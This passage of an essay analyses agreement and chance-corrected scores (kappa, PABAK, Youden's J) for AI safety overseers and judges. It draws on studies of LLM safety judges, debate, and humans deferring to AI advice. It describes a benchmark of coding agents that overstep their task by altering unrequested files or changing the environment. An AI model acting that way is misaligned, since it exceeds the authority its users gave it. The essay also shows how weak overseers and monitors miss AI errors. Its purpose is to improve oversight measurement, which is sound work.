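*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) makes the medical version of the argument. In its example, which uses counts invented to resemble a published study, two rheumatologists look at pairs of X-rays from 46 patients and decide whether joint damage has progressed. When they see the X-rays in chronological order, they agree on 38 patients, 33 with progression and 5 without. When they don't know the order, they again agree on 38, but 13 have progression and 25 do not. Agreement is 82.6% both times, yet kappa is 0.45 in the first case and 0.63 in the second. The doctors saw progression in about 80% of patients when they knew the order and in 37% when they did not.

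De Vet and colleagues explain the difference by separating agreement from reliability, which compares the size of the errors with how much the cases vary. Their example is a weighing scale with an error of half a kilogram. It can easily tell adults apart but is poor for newborn babies, whose weights are much closer together. For measurements like these,

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance of the errors).

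If a scale's errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, its reliability would be 0.998 for adults whose weights had a standard deviation of 12 kg, but only 0.50 for babies whose weights had a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, even though it would be equally accurate for both. Kappa behaves like this reliability measure, and a sample in which nearly every answer is safe is like the babies because it has little variation.

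A doctor usually wants to know whether a colleague would give the same diagnosis. For that, de Vet and colleagues recommend specific agreement, calculated separately for each label. If both raters use a label a times, and only one of them uses it on d other items, then

agreement on the label = 2a / (2a + d).

For the X-rays in chronological order, this gives 0.89 for "progression" and 0.56 for "no progression". A doctor who sees no progression should therefore expect a colleague to agree only slightly more than half the time, and could not learn this from the 82.6% or the 0.45. In the running example, agreement is 56/100 = 0.56 for "unsafe" and 256/300 = 0.85 for "safe". Machine-learning researchers call the figure for "unsafe" the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the hit rate, 0.70, and the share of flags that are correct, 0.47.

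Specific agreement also changes with prevalence, as de Vet and colleagues acknowledge. With the overseer's error rates fixed, agreement on "unsafe" would be 0.74 if half the answers were unsafe and 0.12 if 2% were. They reply that the change now has a direct meaning, because it describes the chance that another rater would agree. This is fair, but it weakens prevalence as an objection to kappa, which would be 0.09 in the second case. The similarity is no accident. If D is the share of items on which two raters disagree and q is the pooled share of labels that say "unsafe", then

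agreement on "unsafe" = 1 − D/(2q)

Scott's pi = 1 − D/(2q(1 − q)).

When q is small, 1 − q is close to 1 and the two formulas give nearly the same number. So for rare harms, a chance-corrected coefficient is roughly a measure of agreement on the rare label.

De Vet and colleagues also accept that reliability is the right thing to measure in some cases, such as screening a large population for abnormalities or testing whether raters can distinguish the categories of a new classification. An overseer that searches thousands of answers for a few dangerous ones is doing something very like screening. Their argument against kappa is therefore strongest when a team wants to know how far to trust a particular label, and weaker when it wants to know whether the overseer can tell unsafe answers from safe ones.

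### Why adjusting kappa for prevalence does not help

Some researchers report an adjusted version of kappa beside the original. Ted Byrt, Janet Bishop and John Carlin proposed the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) in 1993. It replaces the two counts of agreement with their average, does the same for the two counts of disagreement, and calculates kappa from the result. In the running example, 28 and 128 become 78 each, and 12 and 32 become 22 each. Both raters now appear to use each label half the time, so chance agreement is 0.50. With two labels, PABAK therefore equals 2 × accuracy − 1, the same as the fixed-rate correction, so the overseer scores 0.56. PABAK does not estimate kappa on a balanced set, which would be 0.50 for this overseer. Like the fixed-rate correction, it gives high scores to raters who mostly or always give the common label. If 2% of answers were unsafe,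 the overseer's PABAK would be 0.60 and that of the "always safe" rule would be 0.96.

A recent medical benchmark shows how much the choice of score matters. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A board-certified radiologist with eight years of experience labelled each of the 865 answer options for whether acting on it could cause meaningful harm ("high-risk"), whether it directly supported an unsafe recommendation ("unsafe"), and whether it contradicted the evidence supplied ("contradiction"). A second radiologist, with six years of experience and no board certification, then labelled every option without seeing the first radiologist's labels.

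If the first reader's labels are the reference, the published percentages determine the second reader's error rates, which appear in the last two columns:

| Label | Share given the label by first and second reader | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 33.4% and 69.0% | 59.8% | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Unsafe | 9.8% and 20.5% | 79.4% | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
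| Contradiction | 39.5% and 3.8% | 61.7% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Raw agreement and PABAK are both slightly higher for contradictions than for high-risk options, but the second reader found 269 of the 289 high-risk options and only 22 of the 342 contradictions. Kappa ranks the two labels more sensibly, but only the error rates show that, by the first reader's standard, the second reader called far too many options high-risk and hardly any contradictory.

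PABAK is highest for the "unsafe" label, at 0.59, even though the second reader missed half of the options the first reader labelled unsafe. A reader who never used the label would have agreed with the first reader 90.2% of the time and scored 0.80. Wind and colleagues report PABAK because kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label is rare. They are right about kappa, but here the adjustment hides how often the second reader missed unsafe options.

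They attribute the disagreements to different thresholds, with the second reader more willing to call an option high-risk or unsafe and less willing to call it contradictory. Different thresholds explain the disagreements over the high-risk label well, but probably only partly explain those over contradictions. The second reader's sensitivity, d', was about 1.3 for high-risk options but 0.5 for contradictions, so the readers also seem to have disagreed about which options were the most contradictory.

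### Rare violations in recent safety research

When almost every label is the same, a pair of scores can still leave the important question unanswered. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six language models gave the same safety verdict when a response was translated into other languages. It reported the percentage of matching verdicts beside Krippendorff's alpha. On responses about regulated advice and automated decisions, Command-A matched its own safety verdict 98.67% of the time but had an alpha of 0.09. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched its own verdict only 80.04% of the time but had an alpha of 0.58. GPT-4o-Mini never changed its verdict, and the paper gives no alpha for it because alpha is undefined when there is only one label.

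Vishnubhotla and colleagues included the percentages because a skewed set of labels can lower a corrected coefficient even when judges usually agree. They also conclude that high overlap with a low alpha, as in Command-A's case, reflects the prevalence of one label and is not evidence of reliability. Alpha is almost the same as Scott's pi in large samples, so the formulas above imply that Command-A repeated its rarer verdict in another language only about one time in ten, compared with about three times in four for Haiku.

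The gap between raw agreement and kappa is even wider in Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their task, for example by altering files they were not asked to touch. The researchers use a language model to detect four kinds of violation. To check it, they had three people label 200 runs, took the majority's label as the reference, and compared it with the labels of three candidate judges. They chose Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest average agreement:

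| Violation | Gemini's agreement with people | Gemini's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the wrong files, or too few | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Failing to follow the instruction | 72.0% | 0.37 |
| Changing the computing environment unnecessarily | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Using excessive resources | 93.5% | −0.02 |

Do and colleagues attribute the negative values mostly to the prevalence paradox. Violations of the last two kinds were rare, so chance agreement was close to 1 and a few disagreements were enough to push kappa below zero.

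The arithmetic is right, but the numbers also reveal a worse problem. An agreement of 92.5% means that Gemini and the people disagreed on 15 of the 200 runs. If they had both flagged even one run for an environment violation, kappa would have been positive. The same is true of excessive resource use, with 13 disagreements. Assuming that agreement and kappa come from the same 200 runs, the figures for all three judges fit only one set of counts:

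| Judge | Environment violations caught (of 1) | Other runs flagged | Resource violations caught (of 3) | Other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 51 | 2 | 103 |

People found one environment violation, and all three judges missed it. Kappa is −0.01 for each judge, although their false-alarm rates were 2%, 7% and 26%. This is strong evidence for reporting errors by class, because the difference between 3 and 51 false alarms matters to anyone who has to check them.

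It also casts doubt on some of the benchmark's results. Gemini flagged environment violations in about 6% of runs in the main experiment, and in as many as 53% of one agent's runs on one type of task. It flagged 7% of the 200 runs that people checked, and they confirmed none of those flags. Most of the flags behind the published rates for this violation could therefore be false alarms. The people may also have missed some violations, since Do and colleagues found that most disagreements involved exceptionally long logs.

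### What uncorrected rates leave open

Defenders of kappa can point to these counts too. Gemini's negative kappas were a true warning that its flags were unreliable, and anyone who dismissed them as a paradox would have missed it. The same applies to the running overseer when 2% of answers are unsafe. A hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 look respectable, yet only 28 of its 420 flags, or 7%, would be correct. With p for prevalence, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

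share of flags that are correct = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

The overseer would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20% to 1.4%, without catching fewer dangers, for half its flags to be correct at this prevalence. Few readers would work this out from the two error rates, but a reader who sees a kappa of 0.09 will at least know that something is wrong.

But the warning is about how useful the flags are, and the overseer still distinguishes safe from unsafe answers as well as it did when half were unsafe. Even when only 2% of answers are unsafe, one that it flags is more than three times as likely to be unsafe as an average answer. A team that wants the warning can report the share of flags that are correct alongside the error rates. This is clearer than kappa because it shows which kind of error is causing the problem.

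Uncertainty about the hit rate is harder to deal with. If the prevalence were 2%, a sample of 200 answers would contain only about four unsafe ones. An overseer that caught three of them would have a hit rate of 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.99. Gemini's failure to catch any of three resource violations is compatible with a true hit rate as high as 0.71. A team would need about 2,000 randomly chosen answers to get 40 unsafe ones, and even then the margin of error would be about ±0.14. The team could test fewer answers by adding unsafe ones on purpose, but it would then have to use the real prevalence to calculate the share of correct flags. Correcting for chance would not reduce the uncertainty, but readers can easily overlook it if a report gives a hit rate without the number of unsafe answers.

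Uncorrected figures are also easy to misread. Many people would take 75% accuracy on a balanced test to mean that the overseer knows three quarters of the answers, but under the knowledge-or-guess model it knows half. *Why kappa?* (2022), a blog post by a peer reviewer, describes a paper whose authors judged their raters' agreement good only because the raw percentages were high. One anecdote cannot show how common the mistake is, but the reviewer calls it an old one.

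Splitting accuracy by class makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. A reader could still take a hit rate of 0.70 to mean that the overseer recognised 70% of the dangers, although some of the hits may have been lucky guesses. Subtracting the false-alarm rate would allow for luck, but this gives Youden's J, which is itself a correction for guessing.

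## What overseers do when they do not know the answer

Youden's J, kappa and the fixed-rate correction all assume that an overseer who doesn't know an answer has no information about it. This is often false. A nurse who has forgotten the safe limit for a drug may still remember that it is well under a gram. Such partial knowledge makes the right answer more likely but not certain, and it tends to raise the corrected score. An overseer may also have a misconception, like a patient's relative who is sure that herbal remedies never interact with medicines. Misconceptions produce wrong answers more often than chance would, which lowers the corrected score.

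### Ruling out wrong options

Suppose an overseer can rule out two of the four options on every question and guesses between the other two. It will be right on 50% of the questions on average, and the fixed-rate correction gives (0.50 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.33. An overseer that knew a third of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest would get the same score, although the first overseer is never certain of an answer.

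In general, an overseer who rules out e of the m options has an accuracy of 1/(m − e) and a corrected score of

e / ((m − 1)(m − e)).

With four options, the expected score per question is 0.11 points after ruling out one wrong option, 0.33 after ruling out two and 1 after ruling out all three. In Frary's example, a student rules out one option on each of 15 questions and guesses among the rest. The student gets five right and ten wrong on average, and so scores 5 − 10/3, or about 1.7 points, without knowing any of the answers. Examiners used to tell students not to guess. Frederick Davis, a psychometrician, objected in 1967 that students who ignored this advice would tend to outscore equally able students who followed it.

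A score of 0.33 is too high if only certainty counts as knowledge, because the overseer then knows nothing. It is arguably too low if all information counts, because an overseer who has halved a list of four equally likely options has in effect answered one of the two yes-or-no questions needed to pick out the right one.

With binary labels, ruling out one label reveals the answer, so partial knowledge can only be a leaning towards "safe" or "unsafe". An overseer whose hunches were right 78% of the time would have a corrected score of 0.56, the same as in the running example.

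In safety work, the value of ruling out options depends on where the wrong options come from. Suppose a test question offers 5 mg, 50 mg, 5 g and 50 g as the dose of a drug, and 50 mg is right. An overseer who knows only that nobody takes grams of this drug can discard two options. In deployment, the AI recommends a single dose without alternatives. The overseer will object if the AI recommends 5 g, but can't tell whether 5 mg is a mistake.

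I would therefore count elimination as knowledge when the wrong options resemble the AI's real mistakes. They do when the overseer compares two answers that a model wrote, since rejecting the worse one is the whole task. Wrong options that a test-writer made up are less likely to resemble them, because a capable AI probably makes few mistakes that a layperson could dismiss at once.

### What models lose when options are pooled

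In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much language models gain from eliminating wrong options. They combined the options from several questions about the same passage, image, video or topic into one list. The model had to match each question with an option and could use each option only once. In QuALITY, a reading test, five questions with four options each became one task with 20 options. Even when a wrong option was easy to dismiss for its own question, the model still had to consider it for the others. For each question, it also had to rule out the right answers to the neighbouring questions.

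They tested 18 models on eight benchmarks, and the models answered without reasoning at length first. On each benchmark, every model they tested lost accuracy when they pooled the answer options, by between about 0.01 and 0.27. The table below shows the results for QuALITY. The knowledge-or-guess model predicts a loss, shown in the last column, because a blind guess succeeds one time in four with separate questions but only one time in 20 with the pool.

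| Model | Accuracy with four options | Accuracy with 20 pooled options | Loss | Loss if unknown answers were blind guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.955 | 0.923 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.808 | 0.669 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.712 | 0.474 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.704 | 0.467 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

Eltahir and colleagues call the whole loss "elimination credit", but part of it comes from lucky guesses that pooling removed. Still, the weaker models lost about three times as much as blind guessing could explain, so they must have answered many questions with partial knowledge. Gemini's loss is too small to conclude much from, since regrouping the questions can move a score by up to 0.03.

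The longer prompt does not seem to be the cause. When the researchers kept the 20-option format but replaced every wrong option with a right answer from an unrelated group, each text model did at least as well as it had with four options. The average accuracy of five models was 0.76 with four options, 0.60 with the related pool of 20 and 0.84 with the unrelated pool. The fixed-rate correction changes these averages to 0.68, 0.57 and 0.83. The models and questions were the same each time, so the differences came from the wrong options. A corrected score therefore depends on the particular set of wrong options as well as on the overseer.

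Some of the loss in accuracy may come from flaws in the pools. When three other models checked them, at least two agreed in 7.5% of cases that another option in the pool also answered the question. The experiment does not show that the models were deliberately eliminating options, because a model with only a vague sense of how well each option fits would also lose accuracy when it had more plausible options.

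The one exception to this pattern is Gemma 3 12B on GPQA, the set of expert-written science questions, where it scored 0.311 with four options and 0.299 with 20. If it had guessed at random among all 20 whenever it didn't know the answer, its score would have dropped to about 0.13. It could probably tell which options belonged to which question. On QuALITY, between 82% and 97% of a model's choices were among the question's own four options, compared with 20% for random choice. Matching a question about a molecule with a list of molecules takes some information, but not the kind the test is meant to measure.

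Models can also beat chance without the text that a question is about. The researchers gave three models 3,972 QuALITY questions without the articles. At least two of the three were right on 49.7% of the questions, compared with 15.6% expected from blind guessing. The models may have remembered some articles from training or found hints in the wording of the options. In either case, their answers were not the blind guesses that the corrections assume.

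### False beliefs count against true ones

False beliefs lower an overseer's score more than ignorance does. Suppose an overseer knows the answers to 30% of a set of binary items, gets 20% wrong because of false beliefs and guesses on the other 50%. Its accuracy is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, so its corrected score is only 0.10.

If k is the share known and b the share answered wrongly from false belief, then the expected accuracy is k + (1 − k − b)/m, and the fixed-rate correction gives

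k − b/(m − 1).

With two options, the score is k − b, so each false belief cancels one piece of knowledge. With four options, the same overseer would score 0.23, because a false belief replaces a guess that would have been right only a quarter of the time.

Youden's J doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the overseer's share of true beliefs, k, is the same for safe and unsafe answers, and so is its share of false beliefs, b. The true beliefs add k to the hit rate and the false ones add b to the false-alarm rate. The guesses cancel out as before, so J is again k − b. J is therefore 10% both for an overseer who knows 10% of the answers and guesses the rest, and for one who knows 30%, is misinformed about 20% and guesses the rest.

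In the running example, the overseer made 44 errors. If they were all unlucky guesses, it knew 56% of the answers under the fixed-rate correction. If 20 of them came from false beliefs, there were 24 unlucky guesses and about as many lucky ones, so it knew 132 answers, or 66%. If all 44 came from false beliefs, it never guessed, so it knew 78% of the answers, which is its raw accuracy.

Misconceptions also undermine the usual advice about when to guess. Frary points out that a student who wrongly rules out the right answer and then guesses among the remaining options is certain to lose marks, while a timid student with the same false belief who leaves the question blank will do better.

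### Debates about unfamiliar technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an overseer can recover from a false belief. The study used debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them.

The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. For each, they wrote one pair of general statements and ten pairs of specific ones, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One general pair was about whether anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. A related specific pair was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned supersonic passenger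 flights, and the false one was that it funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable. People who accepted the false general statement were therefore more likely to accept the false specific one.

Participants, none of them experts, first chose a general statement and then a specific one. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of participants with true and false general beliefs, discarding randomly chosen responses from the larger group when necessary. Each participant then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The five experiments produced 507 human judgments, but the main result comes from one experiment with 92 people.

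Before the debate, 38 of the 92 participants were right (41.3%), and afterwards 53 were (57.6%). The corrected scores are −0.17 and 0.15. The 95% interval for the first accuracy is 32% to 52%, so the group may have been no worse than chance, and the negative score may not be a sign of widespread misconceptions. The interval for the second is 47% to 67%, which also includes 50%. Carro and colleagues put participants' average accuracy before the debate at 48.5% across all five experiments, so the 92 probably started low partly through bad luck.

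The evidence for the improvement is stronger than the evidence for either score. Nineteen people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. More answers were wrong to begin with, but if right and wrong answers had been equally likely to change, the 23 switches would have split about 14 to 9. The researchers report p = 0.028 after adjusting for multiple tests.

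In a second experiment, 80 people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements, which could be the false one. Their accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower and finished about nine points higher than this group. But the 95% interval for the final difference runs from roughly −6 to 24 points, so the results don't establish that people end up more accurate after a debate than after questioning one adviser.

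The other human experiments gave similar results. When 89 people read a debate and then answered a question on a different part of the same topic, 58.4% were right, compared with 50.6% beforehand, which was not a significant gain. When the researchers combined individual answers into 72 groups of three, the majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debates and 62.5% after. Letting people discuss a debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

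Below-chance performance is much clearer among people who began with the false general belief. In the main experiment, only 9 of these 45 people (20%, interval 11% to 34%) answered the specific question correctly before the debate, a corrected score of −0.60. Over all five experiments, people with the false general belief answered 67 of 223 questions correctly (30%), while those with the true one answered 176 of 270 correctly (65%). Combining two such groups in nearly equal numbers gives an accuracy close to 50% and a corrected score close to zero, even though people's answers depended strongly on their stated beliefs.

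People may not have held these beliefs firmly. Someone with no opinion about supersonic aircraft might have guessed on the general question and then tried to be consistent on the specific one. This would also make about as many people wrong in one group as right in the other, which is roughly what happened. The answers would still not be independent guesses, but people would have formed the false belief only a minute earlier.

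Debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. When the judges were not told what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant. Accuracy for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91.4% of the time with a true belief and 13.1% with a false one. Its average was 52.3%, or 0.05 after correcting for guessing. Debate raised its accuracy to 93.4% with a true belief and lowered it to 8.1% with a false one, but helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose average rose from 50.3% to 60.1%.

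Claude could answer 85% of the questions when it wasn't instructed to hold a false belief, but its average of 0.05 would suggest that it knew almost nothing about these topics. A model that follows such an instruction doesn't have a misconception in the ordinary sense, but the effect on its score is the same. A safety team could underestimate an overseer's knowledge in this way if the overseer's instructions contained a factual error.

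### Answers people would have left blank

If people who say "don't know" have no relevant information, they should do no better than chance when made to answer. The clearest test of this with two labels is *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores* (1999), a study of medical students at Maastricht University. After a second-year and a third-year course, students marked statements as true, false or "don't know". They then replaced every "don't know" with true or false.

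The replacements beat chance by 4.5 percentage points after one course and 5.9 after the other, an accuracy of about 55%, or corrected scores of 0.09 and 0.12. The students had only a little partial knowledge, but it still affected their marks, because cautious students missed points that bolder ones gained. The average loss was 2.5 and 3.4 percentage points of the total score, compared with a standard deviation of 11 between students. However, scores were more reliable when students could answer "don't know", at 0.72 and 0.74, than when they could not, at 0.66 for both courses.

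*An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2007) found that when people who had answered "don't know" gave a best guess, they did statistically no better than chance. Consistent with this, *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* estimates from several survey studies that only about 3% of people who know a fact say they don't know it.

The two results are compatible. The medical students had just taken a course on the subject, so many of them would have half remembered the material, whereas a survey respondent may never have heard of the politician. The students also stood to lose marks for a wrong answer, which gave them a reason to say "don't know" even when they had a hunch. Frary reports that in several studies, students did better than chance when they went back and answered questions they had first left blank. A weak overseer with no training in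 the subject may be more like the survey respondents, and a generalist reviewer with some medical education may be more like the students.

*A Little Bias Goes a Long Way* (Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo, 2013) points out a flaw in the Maastricht method. Students get a second attempt only at the questions they skipped, so the extra thinking time might account for the better answers. Philip Higham's alternative was to have people answer every question once and mark each answer as a real attempt or a guess. The two methods gave very similar results.

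Arnold and colleagues also describe earlier work on three psychology exams. On average, students treated 25% of their answers as guesses, but they would have scored best by treating only 10% that way. They did not improve from one exam to the next, although a small bonus for correct "guesses" may have encouraged them to be cautious. The number of "don't know" answers therefore depends on people's caution as well as their ignorance.

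A person who answers wrongly may still have partial knowledge. In *A comparison of integrated testlet and constructed-response question formats* (2014), students could earn half a mark if their second choice was right and a tenth of a mark if their third was. After a wrong first choice, blind guessing would earn 30% of the available partial credit on average. The top scorers earned 56%, and the bottom half of the class also earned more than 30%. They may have worked out the answer only after learning that their first choice was wrong, but they could hardly have done so without relevant knowledge.

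Language models often choose an answer even when none of the options is right. Eltahir and colleagues removed the right answers to two of the five questions in each QuALITY group and told the models to write "none" where the answer was missing. Seven of the eight open-weight models still chose an option for at least 87% of those questions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 17%. When the questions were asked separately, with a printed "none of these" option, the rates fell to between 10% and 56%. But ten of the eleven models then also declined more questions that had a right answer.

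### Hunches and false beliefs in the same score

Partial knowledge raises a corrected score above the share of answers an overseer knows for certain, and misconceptions lower it. An overseer can have both. Suppose the overseer in the running example knew 112 answers, got 20 wrong because of false beliefs, and had hunches about the other 68 that were right 44 times. It would have 156 right answers and a corrected score of 0.56. That matches the share of answers it knew, but only because the two errors cancelled out. With better hunches or fewer false beliefs, the same formula would give the wrong share.

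To find partial knowledge, a team can make the wrong options more plausible, as Eltahir and colleagues did, and measure how much more accuracy falls than the loss of lucky guesses would explain. For binary labels, it could compare accuracy on obvious dangers with accuracy on subtle ones. A team can also use elimination testing, in which people cross out every option they believe is wrong. *Integrated Testlets and the Immediate Feedback Assessment Technique* (2013) lists this among several ways to credit partial knowledge, but describes most of them as convoluted. Elimination testing would also add nothing when the only options are "safe" and "unsafe".

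To find misconceptions, a team needs more than one item about the same fact. If all 44 errors in the running example were coin flips, the overseer would get about 22 right when given a second item on each of those facts. If 20 of the errors came from false beliefs and the rest were coin flips, it would get about 12 right. The second item should have the opposite correct label where possible. Otherwise, an overseer that says "safe" whenever it is unsure will repeat its errors and appear to hold false beliefs.

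## Copied answers and mistakes shared with the reference

An overseer can beat chance by using someone else's knowledge, most simply by copying an adviser who is usually right. Errors in the reference labels can also raise or lower the overseer's score. Correcting for guessing doesn't remove either effect, because neither comes from guessing.

### What a copier scores

Suppose an AI adviser is right on 85% of a set of four-option questions, and an overseer who understands none of them accepts every answer. The overseer is then right on 85% too, and the fixed-rate correction gives (0.85 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.80. Kappa is also 0.80 if the right answers and the adviser's answers are both spread evenly across the four options, because chance agreement is then 0.25. Both methods subtract only the accuracy an overseer would get by ignoring the questions. The copier's answers do depend on the questions,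 though only through the adviser, so neither method removes the accuracy gained by copying.

The result is different if the team shows the overseer each of the AI's answers and asks whether to accept or reject it. Suppose 85 of 100 answers are right and 15 are wrong. The copier flags none of them, so its hit rate, false-alarm rate and Youden's J are all 0. Kappa is also 0, as it was for the "always safe" rule in the running example, which also accepts every answer.

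Asking the overseer to accept or reject answers can expose copying only from the AI under review. An overseer who pastes each answer into a second model and reports that model's verdict will get the same J as the second model, which may be high.

If a team knows how accurate the adviser is, it can use that as the baseline instead of 1/m. Suppose the overseer knows a share k of the items and copies the adviser on the rest, where the adviser is right at its usual rate a. The expected accuracy is p = k + (1 − k)a, and so

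k = (p − a) / (1 − a).

Recchia and colleagues tested crowd workers, who were right on 71% of their questions after consulting a model that was right on 75%. This gives k = (0.71 − 0.75)/0.25 = −0.16, whereas the usual correction for two options gives 0.42. The negative score means that the workers lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than they gained by catching the model's mistakes.

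Even an overseer who is more accurate than the adviser may be unable to judge its work. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. People who answered correctly had sent fewer messages, on average 4.5 versus 5.6, and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't. The number of messages is only indirect evidence for this, since people probably also ask more about questions they find hard. An overseer who knew 20% of the answers and copied a 75%-accurate adviser on the rest would be right 80% of the time without finding a flaw in the adviser's reasoning. That advantage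 would disappear if the adviser learned everything the overseer knew.

### Deferring to a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues' first experiment allows a closer look at deference. Each of the 192 crowd workers answered four two-option questions, chosen so that the model, GPT-3.5, got exactly three right when asked directly. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. The researchers also told half of the participants about a possible bonus for good questioning, but this had no significant effect on accuracy.

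When the model's direct answer was wrong, participants were right in 72 of 192 cases, or 37.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were right in about 82% of the 576 cases where the model was right.

With two options, a participant who answers wrongly when the model is wrong has accepted the model's answer. The participants therefore accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and 62.5% of its wrong ones. The difference, J, is about 0.20, less than half of the 0.42 from the fixed-rate correction.

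Even 0.20 may be too high. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people got the right answer despite the model's wrong one. In 20 of them, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant may have followed it. Four people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, six learned nothing useful, one consulted an outside source and one already knew the answer. In the other 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by probing it, or did both. Those 40 are about a fifth of the 192 cases in which there was a mistake to catch.

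Earlier studies of oversight made deference easier to see by telling the adviser which answer to defend, so that it was right only half the time. Let A be the share of right advice that people accept and B the share of wrong advice. With two options and a half-right adviser, their accuracy is

½A + ½(1 − B),

and the fixed-rate correction turns this into A − B. The corrected score then equals J, and a pure copier scores zero. If the crowd workers had behaved the same way with such an adviser, they would have been right about 60% of the time instead of 71%.

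They might have behaved differently, though. Recchia and colleagues wanted to know whether people defer to a model because it is usually right, and people won't develop that trust in an adviser that is wrong half the time. An adviser told to defend a false answer may also argue differently from one that gives a false answer by mistake. A team can avoid both problems by keeping the real adviser and reporting separately how often people accept its right and wrong advice. This leaves a smaller sample of wrong advice, which made up only a quarter of the cases here.

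Separate rates can also show improvements that are hard to see in overall accuracy. Participants who had read arguments for both options were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but the two groups' overall accuracies, 0.73 and 0.69, did not differ reliably. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, catching ten percentage points more of the wrong advice raises overall accuracy by only 2.5 points. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be repeated.

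In the longer study, GPT-4 gave the freelancers 48 answers, of which 12 were wrong. Half of the freelancers also received the model's suggestions about what to look up online. Online research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, even when they were wrong. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But several participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation, and one leaned towards the model because "more often than not, AI is correct". Confidence in wrong answers still rose after the researchers introduced a $15 bonus for each right answer partway through the study.

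Another ten freelancers researched the same questions without seeing the model's answers and averaged 0.73, almost the same as the two groups that saw them (0.73 and 0.74). These ten must have found their answers themselves, while the others could have scored 0.75 without doing any research.

The spread of the scores suggests that many of the others did follow the model. The standard deviation was 0.12 among the ten freelancers who worked without the model and 0.04 among those who saw its answers but no suggestions. If each of 48 answers had an independent 74% chance of being right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.06. Scores closer together than that suggest people gave many of the same answers. Copying would have this effect, but so would a mix of questions that nearly everyone finds easy and questions that nearly everyone gets wrong.

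Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or better forms of assistance. Both models also date from 2023, and copying a more accurate adviser would be more rewarding.

### Resisting advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combines ten datasets with about 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. It applies signal detection theory to the advice itself. The hit rate is the share of correct advice people follow, and the false-alarm rate is the share of incorrect advice they follow. Both rates cover only cases where the person's own judgement differed from the AI's, because a person who already agrees has no need to copy.

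In those disagreements, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. This gives a J of 0.14, so they were poor at telling good advice from bad, but their usual mistake was to ignore good advice. The criterion of about 0.6 indicates a strong reluctance to follow the AI. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and the AI 87%, so they would have done much better by copying it. Weak overseers therefore don't always defer, and a team can't attribute a high score to copying without checking how people respond to wrong advice.

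Elasky and colleagues had model judges evaluate a proposed answer first by itself, then with the opening verdict of a critic, which was a second copy of the model that had proposed the answer. The table below shows how much the judges' acceptance of right and wrong answers changed, in percentage points. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

| Model that proposed the answer | Judge | Acceptance of right answers | Acceptance of wrong answers | J |
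|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +1.8 | −35.0 | +36.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 | +32.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 | +24.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +0.9 | +4.5 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | −0.6 | +4.0 |

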